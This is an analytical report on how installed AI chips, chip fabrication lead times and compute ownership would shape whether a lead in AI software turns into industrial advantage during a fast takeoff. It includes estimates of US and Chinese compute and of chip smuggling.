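# Installed AI Chips and Chip Fabrication as the Link Between a Software Lead and Industrial Scale

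## What is being compared: software leads, AI chips, fabs and factories

One question in AI forecasting is whether a very fast advance in AI would most benefit the side with the better AI or the side with more factories. Better AI can design machines, plan production and direct workers and robots, but it runs on computer chips, and a side short of chips can run only a little of it at a time. A large manufacturing sector can turn out goods at scale, but very few plants anywhere can make AI chips. Chips may therefore matter more than either advantage, because neither better AI nor more ordinary factories can quickly supply more of them.

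### Takeoff and its two feedback loops

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts less than about three years.

A software lead is an advantage in models and algorithms, which analysts measure in months or in extra performance from the same hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. Converting months into extra performance requires an estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that efficiency doubles every year or less. At one doubling a year, a four-month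 lead gets about 26% more work out of each chip. If a takeoff sped progress up to one doubling a month, the same lead would get sixteen times as much work out of each chip. This conversion leaves out the possibility that a more capable model can do work that no number of copies of a weaker model could do.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. This already happens on a small scale when a programmer uses an AI assistant to write the code that trains the next assistant. If the next assistant is better at the job, the one after it arrives sooner. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output driven by AI-directed labor and by machines that build more machines. A small-scale example is a machine shop that uses its lathe to make the parts for a second lathe, then uses both to make two more.

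Forethought expects the industrial loop to start later and, at first, to run more slowly. Office work, and AI research in particular, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves far more written records to learn from and avoids real-world frictions. The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. By Forethought's figures, AI chips double in computation per dollar about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency at least yearly, while robots take perhaps one to four years. The industrial loop also has a longer lag, since a developer that has just trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, whereas the maker of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce millions.

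Comparing AI copies with robots leaves out the chips that the copies need. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but every running copy occupies hardware. If Forethought is right about the order of events, very capable AI will exist for a time while factories are still roughly as they are today. During that time, the supply of chips will limit how much AI labor anyone can use, including for directing human workers in existing plants. Later, the loops reinforce each other, because a larger industrial base can build more chips and power plants.

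### What an AI chip is and who makes it

Compute means the computing power available for AI, and most of it comes from specialized chips. Each of these chips is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic dies, or processor dies, do the arithmetic. One die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers of recent chips place two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to them in stacks of memory dies, which hold data and exchange it with the logic dies through thousands of tiny wires. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon, that carries the wiring between them. Joining these parts is called advanced packaging, and the version used by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is called CoWoS. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which combines two large logic dies with eight stacks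 of HBM.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei all design AI chips, but chip designers mostly rely on other companies to make them. A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Wafers are typically 300 millimeters across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). TSMC's fabs, mainly in Taiwan, produce nearly all leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The newest manufacturing processes, now about 3 nanometers and below, are called leading-edge nodes, and Nvidia's Rubin generation uses one of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. TSMC and the memory makers depend on equipment suppliers, above all ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that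 builds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer.

Huawei relies on a largely separate supply chain. US and allied export controls, which limit sales of AI chips, HBM and chipmaking tools to China, have restricted Huawei's access to TSMC.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest link in such a chain. That link is the binding constraint, and adding more of any other input changes little until its supply grows. Epoch AI judged that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025. A country could have doubled its output of cars and steel that year without producing any more HBM, which is one reason to count fabs separately from factories in any estimate.

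### Measuring compute in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain count of them misleads. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any chip's rated computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, computes it from the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, using 8-bit numbers:

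H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025) report in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's rating, so a million Trainium2s equal about 660,000 H100e.

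The commonest error is to skip the conversion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100e the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to 26. Someone who compared chip counts would overstate Huawei's relative output more than sixfold. (For this comparison Epoch AI used a slightly different rating, which multiplies operations by the width of the numbers. The choice usually matters little, but it can shift the ratio between two chips, so it is safer not to mix both ratings in one sum.)

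H100e measures rated arithmetic performance and leaves out memory, networking and software. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, has roughly half the arithmetic rating of an H100 but comparable memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data. Counting it as half an H100 is fair for work that consists mostly of arithmetic. But much of the work of generating a model's answers consists of reading the model from memory repeatedly, and the two chips are closer to equal at that.

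Networking matters because large AI jobs are split across many chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker individual chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

Software determines how much of a chip's rated computing power a user gets. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives a typical range of 35–50% of peak for well-optimized work and as little as 10–20% for less optimized work. Two sides with identical stocks in H100e could thus differ by a factor of two or more in useful output. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their rating than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature.

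The gap between chips' rated and actual performance also changes over time. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for inference, the running of trained models, that takes into account memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. Using that index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An estimate in H100e of how many AI workers the world's chips could support would have understated that year's growth by a factor of about 1.8. This error matters here because directing factories and robots is work for AI agents.

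H100e is still the best single number for comparing the size of two stocks, provided the estimator corrects for the task and doesn't read much into small differences. For most of the intervals in Epoch AI's database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, so a 20% gap between two estimates may be noise.

### Stock and flow

The installed stock is all AI chips already delivered and still usable at a given date. Fab output is the AI computing power that chip factories add to that stock in a quarter or a year. A year's output is large relative to the existing stock, unlike annual car production, which is small relative to the number of cars already on the road. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in H100e terms in 2025, so about two thirds of the computing power in place at the end of the year had arrived during it.

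Computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the installed stock also grows at that rate, which is close to the 2.6-fold that Li measured, the chips present at the start will make up 1 ÷ 2.5^*t* of the total after *t* years. Their share of all the computing done over those years will be higher, because they run from the first day while new chips arrive gradually.

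| Length of the race | Original chips as a share of the stock at the end | Original chips' share of all computing during the race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 89% |
| 6 months | 63% | 79% |
| 1 year | 40% | 61% |
| 3 years | 6% | 19% |

These figures describe the world as a whole and assume steady growth, no retirements and equal use of every chip. Still, they show why a short race depends mainly on the chips already installed. A side that begins a three-month takeoff with few chips can do almost nothing about it, since even doubling its purchases would add very little to its stock before the takeoff ends. At this rate of growth, new chips make up half the stock after nine months. After three years the starting stock is a small part of the total, and access to fab output matters far more. Takeoffs that are "fast" in the sense of taking under three years can therefore need quite different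 estimates, depending on their length.

Sales data also somewhat overstate how many chips are usable at a given time. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but some of these are not yet in a data center with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. A delay of a few months hardly matters over three years, but it could remove a good part of one side's apparent gains in a six-month race.

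### The two main positions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Why America Wins* that compute is decisive because algorithmic secrets leak too easily for a large software gap to last, while chips are hard to obtain. It forecasts that the United States will keep about five times China's compute through 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion does not happen until the 2030s.

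Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill take seriously the possibility that an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. They discuss it in the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, along with whether authoritarian countries might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with who reaches very capable AI first, and Davidson and MacAskill with what happens once machines start to build machines. If they disagree, it is over whether an early lead in AI lasts long enough, and comes with enough chips, for its holder to build up industry before a rival with more factories catches up in software.

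The first step in estimating how a software lead translates into industrial scale is to compare the length of the takeoff with the time it takes to build fabs, power plants and factories. This comparison shows how much weight to give installed chips and how much to give new production. The next step is to count the installed chips, identify who controls them, and calculate how much work they can do. The estimator then adds the output of the fabs, allowing for their concentration in Taiwan and for the effect of export controls on each side's share. Once the supply of compute is known, the estimator can test whether chips run short before robots, energy and materials do, and then whether a lead in chips turns into a lead in industry. The last step is to work out the conditions under which chips, rather than factories, decide the outcome.

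## Compare the length of the takeoff with the time it takes to build

If an input to industrial power takes longer to build than the takeoff lasts, its total stays close to its starting level. The side that starts with most of it will then probably still have most of it at the end, unless it sells, rents out or loses what it has. For inputs that can grow quickly, the starting distribution matters less than who can add to them fastest.

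An input is expandable only if the additions are large relative to what already exists, so a short lead time is not enough. AI chips meet this condition even though new fabs take years to build. Adding a car factory that takes 18 months to build hardly changes a country's industrial base.

### How long each input takes

The quickest way to add compute is to switch on chips that have already arrived. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter and only 12 million if it took two. With the one-quarter lag, running compute could still have grown by 25% in three months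 even if all chip production had stopped then.

The next chips to arrive would come from wafers already in production. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language account of TSMC's earnings call, reports that the company's inventory stood at 82 days in the third quarter of 2026. Inventory includes raw materials and finished wafers as well as unfinished ones, so this is only a proxy for production time, but it suggests very roughly three months. Packaging and installation take additional time, so a wafer that enters the line on the first day of a six-month takeoff would yield working chips only toward the end.

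Data centers can grow almost as quickly where a site already exists. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, grew from about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. It was then the largest AI data center in the world, so doubling in five and a half months is probably closer to a best case than to an average one. A new site also needs a building and a power supply, and a reasonable working assumption is that it takes one to two years.

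Fabs take much longer to build. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts," according to the industry site SemiWiki. Focus Taiwan, a news service, describes the second period as the time needed to begin mass production, which would make the first useful output later still. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts construction at two to four years, and sometimes longer.

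Individual cases vary more than these ranges suggest. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and, according to Focus Taiwan, began commercial production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. The company builds faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, where it was already building another, and it plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Planning may have begun earlier, and full output will come after volume production starts, but an experienced builder repeating a known process can evidently start production in less than three years.

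A company that already has an empty fab building, or shell, skips construction. TSMC planned to start moving tools into the shell of its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2026, and it now expects production in the third quarter of 2027, about a year later. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), citing Nikkei, puts the time needed to qualify the lines and ramp up output at up to a year after the tools are in place. The most advanced chips can take longer, since making them involves more than 1,000 steps.

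By contrast, Forethought estimates that an ordinary factory takes one to two years to build, or under a year if its owners rush. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling under AI direction would take about a year, based on what factories and robots can produce relative to their cost, though elsewhere in the same note it says a few years.

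| Input | Lead time | Source | Takeoff of six months | Takeoff of three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to 3 months | Epoch AI | Expands | Expands |
| Finishing a wafer already started | Roughly 3 months | 张 (proxy) | Expands at the existing fabs' pace | Expands |
| Doubling a large data center on an existing site | 5–6 months | Epoch AI (one fast case) | Expands a little | Expands |
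| Ordinary factory | 1–2 years | Forethought | Fixed | Expands |
| First AI-driven doubling of robots | 1 year to a few years | Forethought | Fixed | Probably expands |
| Equipping and qualifying a finished fab shell | 1–2 years | TrendForce | Fixed | Expands |
| New leading-edge fab at full output | 3–5 years | SemiWiki | Fixed | Mostly fixed |

In a six-month takeoff, almost everything that matters is already in place or on order. A three-year takeoff is long enough to expand some inputs but not others. A side with too few ordinary factories could build more in that time, but a side with no leading-edge fabs would probably still have none in full production at the end. Fab output would still grow, because fabs already under construction would open and existing ones would make better chips. The estimator should therefore take the list of fabs as given and project what they will produce.

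In a ten-year takeoff, everything in the table changes. A side could build one generation of fabs, learn from it and build a second. Its starting position would then matter mainly as a head start in skills, suppliers and money.

### Adding up compute over the takeoff

For compute, the comparison can be made exact. If a takeoff lasts for a time *T*, then:

compute at time *T* = starting stock + additions up to *T* − retirements up to *T*

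At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li measured, and ignoring retirements, a starting stock of 100 units becomes 161 after six months, 260 after one year and 1,758 after three years.

A stock that grows 2.6-fold a year is, at any moment, growing at about 96% of its size per year (the natural logarithm of 2.6 is 0.956). If fab output stayed at its first-day level, the fabs would add about 96 units a year to a starting stock of 100. Adding more than that would require higher output, which can come from new fabs, chips that get more computing power out of each wafer, or wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones.

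| Length of takeoff | Chips present at the start | Additions at the first day's rate | Additions from growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 1 year | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| 3 years | 6% | 16% | 78% |

New chips here overtake the starting ones in capacity after just under nine months, and other assumptions do not move that point very far. It comes after seven months at the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for the period since 2022, and would come after twelve and a half months if fab output froze on the first day. The total computing done by new chips during the takeoff overtakes the total done by the starting chips later, at about 16 months.

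So "the existing stock decides" is a fair summary only for takeoffs shorter than about a year. In a three-year takeoff, most of the total comes from growth in fab output.

The same weights give each side's share of the world's compute. If *w* is the starting chips' fraction of the final total, then:

final share = *w* × share of the starting stock + (1 − *w*) × share of the additions

A side that holds 10% of the starting stock but obtains 30% of all new chips would have 18% of the world's compute after six months, 22% after one year and 29% after three. Its better access to new chips would add only eight percentage points to its share over six months, but would almost cancel the effect of its poor start over three years.

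Leaving out retirements makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. In a stock that has grown 2.6-fold every year, scrapping every chip more than three years old would remove only about 6% of the total ever delivered. Owners also have reason to keep old chips during a shortage. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Retirements would matter more in a ten-year takeoff, particularly if growth slowed and old chips became a larger part of the stock.

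The growth rate is a bigger uncertainty. Three more years of 2.6-fold annual growth would multiply the stock of chips almost eighteenfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly additions has slowed since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If growth did slow, the chips installed at the start would stay important for longer.

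### Does chip production policy come too late?

Someone could accept all of this and still conclude that policy on chip production matters little. If takeoff comes soon and is fast, it will be over before the fabs that governments subsidize today open. If AI advances slowly, chips, like any other capital good, will go wherever they earn the most, through trade, smuggling or rental. The gains will then go to the countries that use AI most widely, whoever made or owns the chips, and a government would do better to speed up adoption than to compete for fabs.

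The argument about fast takeoffs is correct for new fabs. A new fab contributes only if it starts production before the takeoff ends. If TSMC began a fab in December 2026 and needed four years to bring it into production, the fab would add nothing to a takeoff that ran from mid-2028 to mid-2029.

The installed stock of chips becomes more important when a takeoff is shorter than the time it takes to build a fab, because nobody can replace that stock in time. If growth continues, most of the computing power in place when a takeoff begins will have arrived during the year before. Nearly all of those chips will come from fabs that already exist if the takeoff is near. Decisions about who may buy those chips can therefore change the starting position within a year or two, even when it is too late to build a fab.

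A wide range of cases falls between these two. For example, if takeoff began in 2029 and lasted three years, fabs begun now could be producing chips for much of that time.

The strength of the argument about slow takeoffs depends on how freely chips can change hands, and there is good evidence that they sometimes can. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. A company with enough money could therefore gain the use of one of the world's large data centers without building it or buying any chips.

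However, renting moves existing compute between users without adding any, and during a shortage, a company may be unable to buy more. According to CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra manufacturing capacity. Long-term contracts commit much of the remaining capacity. When regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia shifted the TSMC capacity to newer chips for which American firms had confirmed orders. That episode shows that production follows demand and that governments can influence where the demand is.

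Imperfect controls can still have such effects. Sanctions have not stopped Russia from exporting oil, but they have forced it to accept lower prices. Anyone who rents chips is also in a weaker position than someone who owns them. If a takeoff were visibly under way, the owner might decide that keeping the chips was worth more than any rent, and its government might forbid the lease.

The objection holds mainly for new fabs, which matter little if takeoff is both near and short. In a long takeoff with open trade, it is also reasonable to put more weight on access to AI and on adoption than on who owns the chips. Neither point is a reason to ignore the installed stock of chips in a short takeoff, or the output of existing fabs in one that lasts a year or two.

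### Uncertain takeoffs and unfinished fabs

It is better to run the calculation for several takeoff lengths and say where the conclusion changes than to treat one length as known. Suppose six months and three years seem equally likely. The average is 21 months, after which the starting chips would be 19% of the total. But they would be 62% after six months and 6% after three years, so an estimate based on the average matches neither case.

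The length of the takeoff may also depend on the chip supply. If AI research needs more compute than the installed chips can provide, progress will slow until the fabs deliver more. A takeoff expected to last six months could then last two years. Fab lead times can also change. TSMC brought production at its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027 under ordinary commercial pressure, and very capable AI might speed up construction further.

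Another common mistake is to count announced fabs as capacity. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC would build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six more abroad, but the Taiwanese figure includes packaging plants, which do not add leading-edge wafers. Large budgets are just as easy to mistake for capacity. TrendForce reports that Wei expected TSMC's 2026 capital spending to add little to output that year and only marginally to output in 2027.

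A safer method is to use each fab's stage of completion to estimate what it can produce before the takeoff ends, and count only that. At TSMC's Arizona site, for example, only the first fab counts if a takeoff begins in January 2027 and lasts six months. If it lasts three years, the second fab contributes from late 2027, and the third, already under construction, might contribute toward the end. The fourth would probably add little or nothing, although CNAS found that customers had booked all of its capacity before construction began.

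## Count the installed AI chips and find who controls them

The shorter the takeoff, the more it matters how many chips are already installed when it begins and who can use them. Nobody publishes a full inventory. Epoch AI provides the most complete substitute, with separate databases of the chips designers have sold, the companies that own them and the countries where they end up. Much of the disagreement over how much compute a country has comes from treating figures for ownership, location and use as if they measured the same thing.

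### How many chips there are

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Josh You and colleagues use a different method for each designer. For Nvidia and AMD they begin with revenue:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model

The resulting range can be wide, as it is for AMD. The company disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and press and analyst reports put the price of one leading model, the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000. If that model alone had brought in $5 billion, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 of them. Uncertainty about how much revenue came from each model widens the range further. You et al. account for these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, computes the result and repeats this many times. They report the median and an interval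 that contains 90% of the results.

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that reports its revenue from AI hardware. You et al. estimate Google's share of that revenue and divide it by a likely chip price, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, they start from data centers. Two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge that to be about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million chips, or about 1.7 million H100e, with a plausible range of two to three million chips. For Huawei, they rely on outside estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

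Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which Nvidia's statements about shipments support, and least confident in its Trainium figures. The stronger Nvidia figures make the total more reliable, since Nvidia accounts for more than half of it.

These methods produced the total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, which is already far out of date. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li measured, designers' cumulative sales would have grown from about 12 million H100e in mid-2025 to about 31 million in mid-2026, and would reach about 50 million by the end of the year. Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100e would alone bring the total to 43 million. Broadcom also shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. An estimate made in December 2026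 from the end-2025 total would miss more than half of the chips.

The comparisons below still use the end of 2025, because estimates of ownership, smuggling and use all exist for that date.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta run large cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. For its *AI Chip Owners* database, the source of these figures, Epoch AI divides each chip designer's sales among customers using the designers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases.

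Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google as the largest owner of AI chips, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's total.

The ranking of two owners may be right even when their intervals overlap, because the errors in their estimates tend to run in the same direction. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, most of its large customers probably have more too.

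American companies also keep chips abroad, so location needs separate evidence. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which lets analysts trace them through customs records, as 何 explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Epoch AI combines such records with estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, 何 reports. By number of chips, China's share would be about 18%, which means the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

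Five American companies own 71% of the compute, and 72% of the compute is in the United States. The first figure counts compute by owner and the second by location, and they nearly match by coincidence.

Analysts can also add up known data centers country by country, but this works poorly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used data of this kind and warned that its Chinese figures were lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

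### Why figures for China run from 5% to 14%

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the world's 20 million H100e, almost three times the share that Epoch AI counts as owned by Chinese companies. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two sources include.

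| Chips included | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million | Published figure it comes close to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips that China bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% | |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 1,161,000 | 6% | Epoch AI: just over 5% owned |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 203,000 | 1,364,000 | 7% | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,816,000 | 9% | Epoch AI: about 10% in China |
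| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 2,842,000 | 14% | ChinaTalk: 2.8 million H100e |

The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei because Epoch AI does not count them. ChinaTalk's subtotal for legal purchases and Huawei chips closely matches this figure, but the match is not independent confirmation because ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI's data.

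Adding chips from the other Chinese designers and smuggled chips gives the total physically in China. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, the running total would be about 2 million H100e, or 10%. This is close to the location figure, but the match is only approximate because the location data extend into 2026 and smuggled chips may not appear in customs records. A tenth of the 31 million H100e that existed in mid-2026 would be about 3 million. That is close to ChinaTalk's total, but it would include only chips inside China and apply to a date half a year later.

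The last row is the largest, and ChinaTalk considers it the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate combines known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, with an allowance for unreported ones. Many of these chips belong to foreign cloud companies, so adding China's 14% to the 71% that the five American companies own would count some chips twice.

ChinaTalk also asked a second analyst, Nick Corvino, to work backward from the compute China would need to train and run its models. He reached almost the same total before the two analysts compared notes, which makes a large error less likely. But both methods involve so much guesswork that the close agreement is probably partly luck, and ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

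### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of the compute in China at that time.

The estimate combines evidence from the two ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch AI added up indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about nine tenths of that, and prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court. The group then corrected the sum in both directions:

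smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The last term, the share of smuggling that is detected, widens the range most. Epoch AI's middle guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If half of the alleged compute, or 150,000 H100e, reached China, a 25% detection rate would imply a total of 600,000 H100e. A 10% rate would imply 1.5 million, and an 80% rate less than 190,000. The full simulation, which treats each case separately, has a median of 530,000.

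At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, then adjusted for chips that never pass through a seller. The median estimate is 700,000. Some of the same cases and press reports feed into both results, so they support each other less than independent estimates would.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In the largest case that Epoch AI lists, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median estimate. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, since customs records can also differ for innocent reasons. But C4ADS (2026),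 a research group that investigates illicit trade, says its findings from public records almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

A single new case can change these estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced one large case. Some estimates also count chips while others count H100e, so similar numbers can describe different quantities. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate is 452,000 H100e, or about 378,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e corresponds to about 466,000 chips.

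Smuggling greatly affects China's total but has much less effect on the global balance. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would be only 8% of the world's compute.

### Owning, hosting, renting and using

A single chip can count toward several countries. ChinaTalk's biggest uncertainty about chips abroad is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance. If Oracle owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance, they are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

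ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use such remote chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader's comment under the article disputes this and seems right. If the whole run happens inside one data center, the chips exchange data with one another, not with China. The reader suggests that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

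The user of the chips is also not always the company that built the model. American-owned data centers run Chinese AI models for their customers, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that this helps those models spread. It may well do so, but it does not give a Chinese company control over the chips. An estimate of who can direct factories or research should assign the chips to whoever decides what they work on.

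OpenAI owns hardly any of the chips it uses, but Epoch AI estimates that it was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of all the compute then running. Epoch AI got this figure by converting OpenAI's stated data center capacity of 1.9 gigawatts into chips. Anthropic, which also rents, probably used a little over a million H100e, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta mostly own their chips, but their AI labs seem to use only about half of them. The rest serve cloud customers or run systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements.

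Together these five developers probably used less than half of the world's running compute. Epoch AI now keeps a separate database of compute use, which it often has to estimate from power capacity and spending because developers rarely say which chips they have.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute is likely to rise. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with a threefold increase in the world's stock in 2025. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The leading developers could therefore have a much smaller share of the world's compute left to take over if a takeoff began in 2030 rather than 2027.

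### What someone could redirect in an emergency

A company can probably move chips it owns and operates to new work within hours or days, since this mostly means stopping one program and starting another. Google has the most to gain from this. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and the other half is split between its AI lab (Google DeepMind) and internal uses such as recommendations. Google could take chips away from recommendations without anyone else's permission, though it would lose revenue.

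Taking chips from cloud customers is harder because they have contracts. It would also help the country less, because moving chips adds to the compute available for a takeoff only if they were doing less important work before. Anthropic is one of Google's customers, so Google DeepMind would be taking some of the chips from Anthropic.

This gives a rough upper limit for the United States. If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 and 72% were in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers total 6 to 7 million. If we generously assume that all of those chips were also in the United States, a government that gave the five developers every other AI chip in the country would have raised their compute by about 75%, about as much as the world's stock grows in seven months. That would be a large gain in a six-month takeoff but a minor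 one over three years. The realistic gain is smaller, since businesses and public services depend on some of those chips and many are in small clusters with different owners.

A government also couldn't assume that it controls the chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the activities of companies headquartered in a country and activities on its territory, and stresses that neither connection alone amounts to government control. A government has the best chance of control when it has both connections, as the United States does for most of the world's compute. CNAS argues that the chip shortage gives Washington more leverage and more reason to direct chips to their most valuable uses. But an order could take weeks or months to get through the courts and take effect, and a short takeoff might be half over by then.

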